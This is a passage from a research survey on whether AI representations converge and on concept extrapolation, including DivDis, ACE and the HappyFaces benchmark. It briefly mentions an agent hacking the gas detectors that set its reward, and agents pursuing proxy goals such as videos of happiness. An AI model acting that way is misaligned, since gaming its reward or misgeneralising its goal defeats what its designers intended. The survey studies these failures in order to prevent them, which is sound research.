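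Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a range of visual tasks had similar embeddings, while the embeddings of weaker models varied more. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, they compared which other items each model embedded closest to it. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more these neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that on average the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

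They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world made of discrete events, in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about an event. Consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ approaches their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

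$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If events $a$ and $b$ each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, their pointwise mutual information is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. It would be zero if they were independent. In the idealised world, pictures of two events occur together exactly as often as captions of them do, so a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities between events.

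Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", are hard to draw. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the overlap. Even in the idealised world, the networks converge only on which things occur together, so they could not distinguish the diamond from a perfect replica that appeared in the same surroundings.

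"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports two estimates of how similar colours are, one based on how often they appear together in photographs and the other on language models' embeddings of colour words. Both roughly reproduce a standard map of how people perceive colours. This is good evidence of convergence for colour, but few disputes about how to translate a goal involve colour.

### Disputes over the measurements

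According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), similarity rises with performance only when it is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a rise with another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities, but they attribute most of it to network size. When embeddings contain many numbers relative to the number of items, CKA is high even if the embeddings are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck.

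To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and compute the best match again. After many shuffles, they find the score $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

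Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend, because the best match among shuffled results also depends on the networks' embeddings. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, a drop they could predict from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, CKA still rose with model size. They therefore consider it an open question whether networks converge on the whole pattern of distances.

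Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the 1,024 pictures used for the nearest-neighbour result are too few to reveal fine distinctions. If the collection contains only two cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in both networks. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision network, but a caption about the same model of car for the language network.

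They kept the original 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours in larger collections. With lists of the ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. In the larger collections, two vision models, or two language models, still had an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable only when the lists grew with the collection, so that they always contained its nearest 1%.

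Shi and colleagues point out that an item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it in a larger collection, so the fall is at least partly due to a stricter test. Koepke and colleagues would agree that the test is stricter, but think networks with the same representation should pass it. Their view is supported by pairs of networks that take the same kind of input. Agreement within these pairs stays stable as the collection grows, which shows that networks can agree on close neighbours.

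Short captions also don't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues used AI-written descriptions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving after 100 to 250 words. When they compared how networks rank all the distances between pictures, agreement between vision and language was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77–85%, so agreement doesn't simply decline from broad categories to fine detail.

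They also tested whether the original trend continued in 55 language models. The trend partly held when they ranked recent models by older tests of language prediction and common sense. It levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge, and the line fitted to the earlier models predicted the recent models' overlap less accurately than a simple average did.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes separating whether a measure compares nearby or distant items from whether it compares relations or distances. The usual measures mix these two questions together. Shi and colleagues report that the paper finds agreement in minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest total length of links. But about 88% of the links that two networks share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the earlier result.

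These results are moderately encouraging about carrying broad categories through an ontological crisis. An agent that switched to a model built from a different kind of data could probably find something like "car" again. It would be less likely to find the same judgements about which cars are most alike, and a goal may depend on those judgements when a new case falls near the edge of a category.

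### Translating between text models

The natural latent theorems show only that certain translations exist, but Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found translations between models that turn passages of text into embeddings. Their method, vec2vec, uses a million embeddings from each model, with no passages shared between the two sets, and infers the correspondence from the overall arrangement of the embeddings.

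Vec2vec maps embeddings from both models into a shared space, and from there into either model's space. Training rewards it when another network can't tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and when passages that were similar before translation remain similar afterwards. Training also rewards it for returning an embedding to its starting point after mapping it to the shared space and back, or to the other model's space and back. This last condition resembles de Blanc's use of two maps that nearly undo each other.

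To test a translation, Jha and colleagues compared it with the second model's embeddings of 8,192 passages and checked whether the right one was closest. Random guessing would give the right one an average rank of about 4,096. They also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. These are their results for three of the pairs of models, after training on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia:

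| Translation | Passages | Average cosine similarity | Right passage closest | Average rank of right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | Wikipedia answers and questions | 0.92 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Stella to GTE | Medical records | 0.91 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Granite to GTR | Wikipedia answers and questions | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 0.74 | 60% | 23.4 |
| GTR to E5 | Wikipedia answers and questions | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
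| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,413.8 |

The results for Granite and GTR are impressive because their embeddings have almost nothing in common before translation. Stella and GTE are an easier case because both are based on BERT, an earlier language model, and the right passage is already closest before translation.

The last two rows show that average cosine similarity can be misleading. It hardly changes when GTR and E5 are applied to medical records instead of Wikipedia, but the translation almost stops identifying the right record. Medical records presumably resemble one another, so a translation can be close to the right record and still be closer to a thousand others. An agent that used this translation to carry over a goal about one patient would usually pursue the goal for someone else.

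The method also needs favourable conditions. When Jha and colleagues reduced the data from one of the models to 50,000 embeddings, the share of correct matches fell from 92% to 81%, and with 10,000 it fell to 1%. Removing any one of several parts of the training procedure reduced the share to zero. Translation was also much less reliable to and from CLIP, a model that learned from images as well as text. When they translated into CLIP, the right passage was the closest match to the translation at most 35% of the time, and almost never when translating from one of the models.

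Jha and colleagues claim a universal structure only for networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective. For such networks, they have shown that a program can find a correspondence that nobody specified. But like de Blanc's matching, the program relies entirely on structure, so it could not tell apart two concepts whose positions in that structure are interchangeable.

### Concepts in AlphaZero

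Networks may agree because they have similar designs or learned from similar human data, not because the world favours certain concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Trained models had a CKA similarity of 0.612, whereas untrained models with random parameters had one of 0.864. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, and that the agreement left after training comes from shared design and data.

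The untrained models show that a high score doesn't require shared concepts. But the two scores alone can't rule out that trained models agree on something they have learned, while untrained models agree only because of how their design processes the same words.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero avoids part of this problem because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for human concepts in its network. For each position, the network has an internal state $z$. They represented a concept by a vector $v$ for which the score $v \cdot z$ should be higher when the concept is present in a position than when it is absent. In one layer, this ordering held for 92% of new examples of strategic themes from a standard set of test positions, and for 76% of examples of concepts from Stockfish, another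 chess program.

So a mind that never studied human chess can develop something like human chess concepts. But this is an easy test of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because people and AlphaZero have the same board, rules and aim, and so start with the same ontology.

The main purpose of the study was to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were far enough apart in strength that the better one would expect to score 0.68 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. AlphaZero plans by exploring possible sequences of moves, so for each position they could compare the sequence it chose with weaker ones that it rejected. They looked for the simplest vector that scored the chosen sequence at least as high at every step $t$:

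$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's state in the chosen sequence, $z_t^{-}$ is its state in a rejected one, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. The inequality reverses for plans that avoid something. A vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions as written, so a working version needs a rule that excludes it.

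A vector found this way might describe only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions that exemplified the concept. They trained this student to imitate AlphaZero in some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a candidate only if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

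They then removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors for lack of novelty. To count as new, a vector had to be easier to reconstruct from the network's states during AlphaZero's games than from its states during human games. This test is indirect because it shows only that human games rarely produce the relevant states in AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster might understand an idea but seldom have a chance to use it.

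Finally, Schut and colleagues worked with four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions. The players tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the kingside, where the fighting is already under way. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

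The result suggests that people can learn at least some concepts they did not already share with a machine. That fits the weaker "useful" version of the natural abstraction hypothesis better than the "unique" version. But four players are a small sample, and their improvement after studying AlphaZero's moves could partly reflect practice or familiarity with its style. The players may also have found the same moves using a different concept, which could lead them to different moves in untested positions.

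### Persons, harm and consent

For an agent with human values, the important concepts include person, harm and consent. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) provides a little evidence about the concept of a person. It examines two early language models, ELMo and BERT, by training a classifier on their embeddings to tell names from other phrases. The classifier also had to sort the names into groups of its own, without being told which were names of people. If it made a separate group for people, that distinction must have been prominent in the language model's embeddings.

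The classifier separated people from other named things when it used ELMo's embeddings, but grouped them with countries, cities and nationalities when it used BERT's. BERT's embeddings probably still contained the distinction, because a classifier given the correct categories reproduced them much more accurately, scoring 0.87 out of 1 across all categories, compared with 0.48 without them. Two models may therefore both be able to express a concept even when it is an important division in only one of them.

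In this experiment, "person" means only that a phrase names someone. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would count a fetus, a chimpanzee or an uploaded mind as a person, and nor do the platonic representation studies. Neither those studies nor Michael and colleagues compare human and machine judgements about harm or consent.

High average agreement would not show that two networks agree about such cases. If they had identical neighbours for 1,014 of 1,024 items and completely different ones for the other ten, their average overlap would still be 0.99. If those ten were patients who had agreed to surgery while confused or under pressure, the networks would disagree about the cases where a hospital most needs a concept of consent. A more informative study would deliberately include borderline cases and report them separately, along with how much people disagree about them.

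### Agreement before a change of theory

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. But the networks in these studies learned from photographs and texts that mostly come from the same period and reflect the same science. Two physicists in 1850 could have agreed closely about mass, but their agreement would not have settled which relativistic quantity should replace it. To learn how a concept carries over to a new theory, researchers would have to compare models from before and after a change of theory, and include cases where the theories make different predictions.

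The comparisons also mostly involve networks that represent pictures or text, but an agent needs a model of what its actions will do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence between such models as largely unexplored.

Philosophers would add that two representations can match without it being clear what either represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that networks may share a statistical model of whatever produces their observations, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this. It connects this objection to the disjunction problem. An internal state that responds to both diamonds and replicas could stand for "diamond", with some mistakes, or for "diamond or replica", with none. Two networks with this state would agree on every example, but their agreement would not show which concept they had. The paper suggests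 that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to consider what a system uses its representations for.

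## Concept extrapolation: generating several readings of a goal and choosing among them

If an agent's evidence fits both "diamond" and "diamond or replica", the agent doesn't have to commit to either. It could notice that its goal has become ambiguous, list the readings that fit everything it has learned, and ask someone which is right or act in a way that is tolerable under all of them. Armstrong has developed this approach to concept extrapolation since a 2020 post on model splintering, often with Gorman at their company, Aligned AI.

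*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death to show how a concept becomes ambiguous. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart was easy to check for, and the other features of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain, reliably came with it. Now a patient whose heart has stopped may be up and about the next day, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Doctors generally define death by the brain instead, and would have to revise the definition again if they learned to rebuild brains.

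On this account, every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features and breaks down when those features are no longer correlated. This is why the same breakdown can have several descriptions. Gorman and Armstrong give the example of an agent that hacks the gas detectors that determine its reward. One can say that the concept of a measured concentration has failed, or the link between the concentration and the reward, or the link between the reward and its signal.

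### Moving between imperfect models

Many proposals start from an ideal, such as AIXI's set of all possible programs, and try to approximate it. Armstrong would rather study the step from one imperfect model to the next. Nobody has a complete moral theory for an agent to approximate, but people have moral rules of thumb and opinions about which extensions of them are improvements. An agent may also need only a definition that covers the odd cases it meets, not one that works in every possible universe. And an idealised agent may fail to notice a critical change in its model. AIXI would treat the move from classical to quantum physics like any other update, so nothing in the algorithm would prompt it to slow down or ask a question.

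In the 2020 post, Armstrong describes a model as a triple:

$$M = \{F, E, Q\}$$

$F$ is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. $E$ is the set of environments in which the model is roughly valid. For Newtonian mechanics, $E$ would include only the speeds and energies at which relativity and quantum effects make little difference. $Q$ gives the probability of some facts about the environment given others.

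A new model $M^*$ refines $M$ if it is better by some standard, such as accuracy, and covers at least the same environments. To express this, Armstrong uses a map $q$ that sends some of the new environments, $E^*_0$, to old ones, leaving no old environment out. In the gas example, $q$ forgets the size of the molecules, which the ideal gas model ignores. A reward $R^*$ in the new model is a "refactoring" of the old reward $R$ if it agrees with $R$ wherever the two models overlap:

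$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0$$

Armstrong's condition constrains $R^*$ only in environments with an old counterpart, so two refactorings can differ everywhere else. De Blanc's similar construction, $U \circ \phi$, gives a utility to every new state.

He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which a factory handles "rubes", which are smooth red cubes, and "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs. An agent whose reward is the number of rubes could count red objects, smooth objects or cubes, or use any weighted mixture:

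$$\alpha R_{\text{red}} + \beta R_{\text{smooth}} + \gamma R_{\text{cube}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

All of these give the same total as long as the factory contains only ordinary rubes and bleggs. If a furry red cube arrives, it is worth 1 to an agent that counts red objects, 0 to one that counts smooth objects, and $\alpha + \gamma$ to one that uses the mixture. Armstrong defines a reward as splintered when it has several natural refactorings that disagree.

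If readings didn't have to be "natural", every reward would splinter all the time, because an agent could always count every red object except one particular one. Armstrong excludes such readings by requiring a refactoring to be simple, but he doesn't fix a measure of simplicity or say how much error is acceptable, so splintering is a matter of degree. One reader pointed out that a peculiar reading is sometimes correct. If the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors, a sorting robot should leave those two alone.

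The designers' choice of $E^*_0$ also matters. Suppose the diamond-making agent learns about neutrons. If $E^*_0$ includes samples that contain carbon-14, $q$ drops the neutrons and carbon-14 counts as carbon. If it includes only samples of ordinary carbon, "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" are both natural refactorings, and the agent should notice that its goal is ambiguous.

Armstrong also warns against checking for ambiguity one step at a time. An agent might learn its reward from red cubes while attending only to colour, enter a wider world, conclude that it should count red objects, and only later learn to recognise shapes. Nothing is ambiguous compared with its previous model, but the original training data supports "red" and "cube" equally. The agent should therefore always go back to the training data to check for ambiguity.

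### When a concept can be extrapolated

Armstrong's later posts restate the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. He considers it general enough to describe any change of ontology, but because it is so general, it is easy to construct toy cases in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. He isn't sure that the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking.

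In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Filan asked what makes an extrapolation unique. Armstrong replied that the easiest case is when messy concepts approximate a simple underlying one. Much of physics is like this, but temperature has at least two successors, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the sensation of heat, and the ancient Greek elements have no real successors. Predictions from Greek physics survived instead, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will sink.

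Armstrong doesn't think human values approximate a single underlying utility function, so he concludes that no theory establishes whether they can be extended successfully. His favourite example of a successful extension is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the declaration's writers did not intend. People built the idea of legal equality out of many conflicting feelings about fairness, and might have built a different idea from them. He also thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because humans are clearly distinct from other living species, a distinction that would be less clear if large numbers of Neanderthals had survived.

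Equality before the law is a reassuring example, but the people who call it a success hold the values it produced. Armstrong acknowledges the general problem that people judge whether a concept has been extrapolated well by using values that must themselves be extrapolated. He treats this as an experimental question.

### Faces with captions

Aligned AI's simplest test uses photographs of faces. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a labelled set in which every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. This is a complete spurious correlation, meaning that an unintended feature predicts the label perfectly. The data therefore can't show which feature the designers meant, even with more photographs of the same kind.

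The algorithm also receives unlabelled photographs, some of which pair a smile with SAD or an unsmiling face with HAPPY. An ordinary classifier would probably follow the captions, which are more prominent than the expressions. But a classifier that always followed the faces could be wrong too, since the designers might have wanted a program that reads text. There are four ways to use the two features that fit all the labels:

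| Photograph | Label | Expression | Text | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | happy | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| Unsmiling, SAD | sad | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| Smiling, SAD | none | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| Unsmiling, HAPPY | none | sad | happy | sad | happy |

"Both" requires a smile and a HAPPY caption, while "Either" accepts one or the other. The benchmark requires only the expression and text classifiers. After training them, the algorithm shows a person one photograph that the two classify differently, such as an unsmiling face captioned HAPPY. If the person answers "sad", the algorithm keeps the expression classifier.

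This answer selects a rule, which then labels every other photograph where the two classifiers disagree. A program that merely flagged the photograph as unfamiliar would learn only how to label that photograph. If the classifiers disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 unlabelled photographs, one answer determines the labels of all 1,000, so a mistaken answer gets them all wrong.

The answer achieves this only because there are just two candidates. The "Both" rule would also output "Sad", so an algorithm that considered all four rules would also need a label for a smiling face captioned SAD. In general, choosing among $n$ candidates takes at least $\log_2 n$ yes-or-no answers.

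The unlabelled photographs keep the number of candidates manageable. Armstrong gave Filan the example of images that show one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People notice two features, the upper digit and the lower one. But any stroke of either digit is enough to classify the image, so hundreds of rules fit the labels. New images of a zero above a one show that the two digits can differ. If no image combines the left half of a zero with the right half of a one, the algorithm need not consider those halves separately.

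### Independent readings: DivDis

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method that generates candidate classifiers and then chooses one. Its running example is a classifier that has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand. It may have learned to recognise the animals or the backgrounds, and the label of a single cow in a desert would show which.

DivDis trains one neural network with several output heads. The heads share most of the network, but each makes its own prediction $f_i(x) = \hat{y}_i$ for an input $x$. Training minimises

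$$\sum_i \big[\, C(f_i) + \lambda_2\, S(f_i) \,\big] + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the designers choose. $C$ is the usual penalty for errors on the labelled data, so every head has to fit the labels. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their joint distribution and what it would be if they were independent:

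$$I(f_i, f_j) = D\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i)\, p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

It is zero if one head's prediction gives no information about the other's.

DivDis penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions because rewarding disagreement would not ensure that the heads use different features. A head that always outputs the opposite of another on new photographs disagrees with it completely but relies on the same feature, and the pair has high mutual information. A head could become independent of the others by giving every new photograph the same label. The remaining term, $S$, discourages this by comparing the share of each label in a head's predictions with an expected share, which designers can take from the labelled data.

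In the captioned photographs, suppose that the four combinations are equally common in the unlabelled set. The expression and text classifiers are then independent, with a mutual information of zero. "Both" and "Either" have a mutual information of 0.085, so the objective favours expression and text, as the designers would hope. But suppose that face and caption conflict in only 10% of the photographs. Someone who knows the caption can then usually guess the expression, and the mutual information between the right two classifiers is

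$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.37$$

The objective now penalises the correct answer and pushes the heads towards some other pair of rules. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) prove in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that this term is lowest for the true pair of concepts at only one rate of disagreement, which is one half if each concept applies to half of the new data.

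To choose a head, Lee and colleagues obtain labels for the unlabelled examples the heads disagree about most, then keep the head that gets the most right. Designers could instead label a random sample before training, but they would waste effort on examples where all the heads agree.

A third option, which needs no new labels, is for a person to use visualisation tools to see which part of an image each head relies on and compare this with what ought to matter. Many X-rays in one medical dataset showed collapsed lungs that doctors were already treating with a chest drain, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the drain. A doctor who saw that a head relied on the drain could reject that head immediately.

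### Confident and selective disagreement: ACE

The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) doesn't require the candidate concepts to be independent. In the 2025 version, Daniels and colleagues assume only a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of new examples on which the concepts disagree. Two heads trained on the same labels will already differ slightly on new examples. ACE finds the examples where they differ most and trains them to make confident, differing predictions there.

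With two heads, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, there are two ways to disagree. Let $T_{01}$ be the $k$ unlabelled examples that are most likely to receive a 0 from $\theta_1$ and a 1 from $\theta_2$, according to the heads' current probabilities, and let $T_{10}$ be the $k$ most likely to receive the reverse. The loss on the unlabelled data, leaving out adjustable weights, is

$$\mathcal{L}_T = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[\ell(0 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x, \theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[\ell(1 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x, \theta_2)\big]$$

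where $\ell(y \mid x, \theta)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gives to label $y$. Training adds this to the usual loss on the labelled data.

For example, with 1,000 unlabelled photographs and a lower bound of 10%, $k$ is 50. Suppose $\theta_1$ gives a photograph a 0.3 probability of being happy and $\theta_2$ gives it 0.8. The probability of "sad" from $\theta_1$ and "happy" from $\theta_2$ is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. If that puts the photograph in the top 50, it contributes $-\ln 0.7 - \ln 0.8 \approx 0.58$ to the first sum, and training lowers this by moving the first head's probability towards 0 and the second's towards 1. Photographs outside both groups of 50 contribute nothing, so the heads can agree about them without penalty. The algorithm reselects the photographs for every batch of data and raises the lower bound gradually from zero, so that early guesses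 have less influence.

DivDis, by contrast, considers the heads' predictions on all the unlabelled data, as does another method, D-BAT. D-BAT's loss rewards disagreement on every new example, so the true concepts minimise it only if they disagree on all of them. The true concepts minimise ACE's loss whenever the lower bounds don't exceed the true rates. If a bound is too high, ACE forces the heads to disagree on examples where the concepts agree. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several bounds and taking the highest that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data, though they call their cut-off somewhat ad hoc.

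However, a wrong pair may have as low a loss as the right one. Whenever face and caption conflict, "Both" outputs "sad" and "Either" outputs "happy". The loss above excludes this pair because it also requires disagreements in the opposite direction. A variant for unbalanced data uses the most likely disagreements of either kind, so "Both" and "Either" can do as well on it as expression and text.

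ACE also favours sensible concepts by training the heads to be confident, which pushes the boundary between "happy" and "sad" away from regions that contain many examples and into the gaps between clusters. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such gaps, and cite the natural abstraction hypothesis in support. This assumption is plausible for smiles and captions but less so for consent, because the pressure on a patient can vary continuously, and there may be no gap at the point where agreement stops being voluntary.

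### Acting on several readings

Armstrong told Filan that asking a human is a practical stopgap for current systems and not a central aim of the approach. An agent could also predict what people would say under better conditions, or choose actions that do reasonably well on every candidate. He often illustrates this with an agent that has learned from videos of happy people. Its goal might be human happiness, $R_1$, or videos of happy people, $R_2$. Suppose it has ten units of resources, each of which can produce either one hour of happiness or 100 hours of video:

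| What the agent maximises | Hours of happiness | Hours of video |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 0 | 1,000 |
| $\ln R_1 + \ln R_2$ | 5 | 500 |
| The lower of $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Averaging fails badly here because video produces larger numbers, so the agent makes nothing else. With a weighted average, it would still make only video until it was more than 99% sure that $R_1$ was correct. A weighted average would be expected utility if both rewards were on a scale that reflected how much each hour mattered to the designers, but the training videos don't determine that scale. If video were counted in blocks of 100 hours, the averaging agent would be indifferent between the two uses of its resources, and the worst-case rule in the last row would produce five hours of happiness and 500 of video.

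Armstrong has suggested the sum of logarithms as one conservative rule. It gives the same result whatever scale each reward is measured on, because multiplying a reward by 100 only adds a constant to its logarithm. The rule also builds in diminishing returns, which Armstrong considers a useful feature of human preferences. Few people could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but with diminishing returns, most of the answers they might give would lead to a world with both art and people in it.

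The drawback of this caution is that half the resources go to videos that nobody wanted. With ten readings of this kind, the correct one would get only a tenth. Generating more readings therefore makes it more likely that the right one is on the list, but leaves fewer resources for it.

No mixture works well if the candidates are opposites. Filan imagined someone who wants a high bank balance. On one reading, the reward is the balance itself, $X$. On another, the reward is $X$ only until Bitcoin's public record of transactions reaches a certain length, and $-X$ afterwards. Past that point the average of the two is zero whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to act. Mixing the logarithms of the rewards fails too, because those of $X$ and $-X$ can't both be defined.

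Armstrong replied that an agent should ignore a reversal for which there is no evidence, just as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse tomorrow. He also argued that arbitrary changes tend to cancel, since a value might double as easily as disappear. In his example, 0 and $2X$ do average to $X$, but offsetting a full reversal to $-X$ would require an equally likely $3X$. The agent therefore needs a prior preference for readings that don't reverse its values. Armstrong would derive one from simplicity and from people's views about how their own values should behave. He describes conservative mixtures as more a placeholder than a full method.

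Mixing the candidate goals does not protect a feature that they all leave out. If every person in the training videos was human, none of the candidates has to mention humans, and an agent might replace people with cheerful robots. Armstrong therefore proposed combining the reward with a term such as $\ln Q(e)$, which is lower for situations $e$ that were improbable in the old model. He conceded that this is almost certainly too restrictive as it stands. For example, any date after the end of training would count as unfamiliar, so designers would have to specify which features may change.

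### Is this clustering under another name?

A reader of *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* thought the task looked more like clustering, the problem of sorting unlabelled data into groups, than like coping with an unfamiliar situation. An algorithm could sort the photographs into four clusters and use the labels to identify "smiling, HAPPY" and "unsmiling, SAD". It could then assign one of the remaining clusters to "happy" and the other to "sad". The two ways of doing this give the two classifiers. The reader didn't expect this simple version to win, because its first step ignores the labels, but thought semi-supervised clustering, which uses labels to guide the sorting, might do better.

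The technical part of this objection is right. ACE's bias toward boundaries in the gaps between clusters comes from semi-supervised learning, as Daniels and colleagues acknowledge. Concept extrapolation adds a way of using the resulting groups. Clustering alone doesn't determine whether a smiling face captioned SAD belongs with the happy photographs, and concept extrapolation is meant to keep that question open until someone answers it. Aligned AI replied to the reader that the benchmark is a toy version of a monitoring tool, which would help engineers notice and correct unexpected splintering in a deployed system.

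The objection also shows how the test differs from an ontological crisis. The classifier receives the same kind of pixels before and after the conflicting photographs appear, so it can always process its old examples. An agent that has replaced atoms with quantum fields would have to describe its old examples in the new model, as Soares proposed, before it could look for readings that fit them. Neither DivDis nor ACE includes a way to translate old examples into a new model.

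### Missing readings and questions people can't answer

Armstrong told Filan that generating the right reading is harder than choosing it. He thinks most of the problem is solved if an agent is hesitating between happy people and videos of happy people. He expects an agent with a good model of the world to be able to generate the right reading. The videos will always fit the training data best, but actual human happiness explains the data far better than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved.

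The algorithms don't guarantee that any head will learn the right reading. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting the labels. The number of heads is also limited, and if every new photograph shows an adult, nothing in the data separates "a smiling person" from "a smiling adult". A single question can't reveal that the right reading is missing, because when two heads disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must match the person's answer, even if both have learned the wrong concept. Only further questions could show that neither head is reliable, and asking them reduces how much human effort the method saves, which is what made it attractive.

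The person may be unable to answer. Armstrong distinguishes between preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail and preferences that are fundamentally undetermined. More feedback helps with the first kind. If people have never settled what liberty requires in some new situation, they can still give an answer, but the agent should treat it as a decision, not as evidence of what they already wanted.

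People may also not understand the question. One reader, who valued the approach, pictured an advanced AI in which one inscrutable abstract concept diverges from another. An image classifier can show people the photographs it is unsure about, but it is unclear what such an AI would show them. The reader suggested making the AI want to find out what people would prefer in the ambiguous case, so that it would use its own intelligence to ask the question well. But the questions would then depend on that motivation, so they could not protect anyone if the motivation had gone wrong.

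## What concept extrapolation has achieved in experiments

Experiments on concept extrapolation have mostly used questions that people can answer. In the main tests, the labels fit either of two features that anyone can tell apart, such as a smile and a caption. The researchers know both features in advance, so they can measure how well an algorithm separates them. The early results, from 2022 and 2023, are now mainly of historical interest, and the fullest comparison dates from 2025.

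### HappyFaces

The captioned photographs from the previous section belong to HappyFaces, a benchmark Aligned AI released in 2022. Its difficulty depends on the mix rate, here the share of unlabelled photographs in which face and caption conflict. Low mix rates are harder because fewer photographs show that the two features can differ. They also matter more in practice, since a deployed system should notice an ambiguity early. Aligned AI ultimately wanted a method that could detect an ambiguity from a single image.

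The test photographs contain all four combinations of face and caption in equal numbers, and the score is the average accuracy of the expression and text classifiers. A score of 0.75 is worth nothing. Suppose an algorithm learns only to read captions and submits the same classifier twice. It gets every caption right but only half of the expressions, because face and caption conflict in half of the test photographs:

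$$\frac{1.00 + 0.50}{2} = 0.75$$

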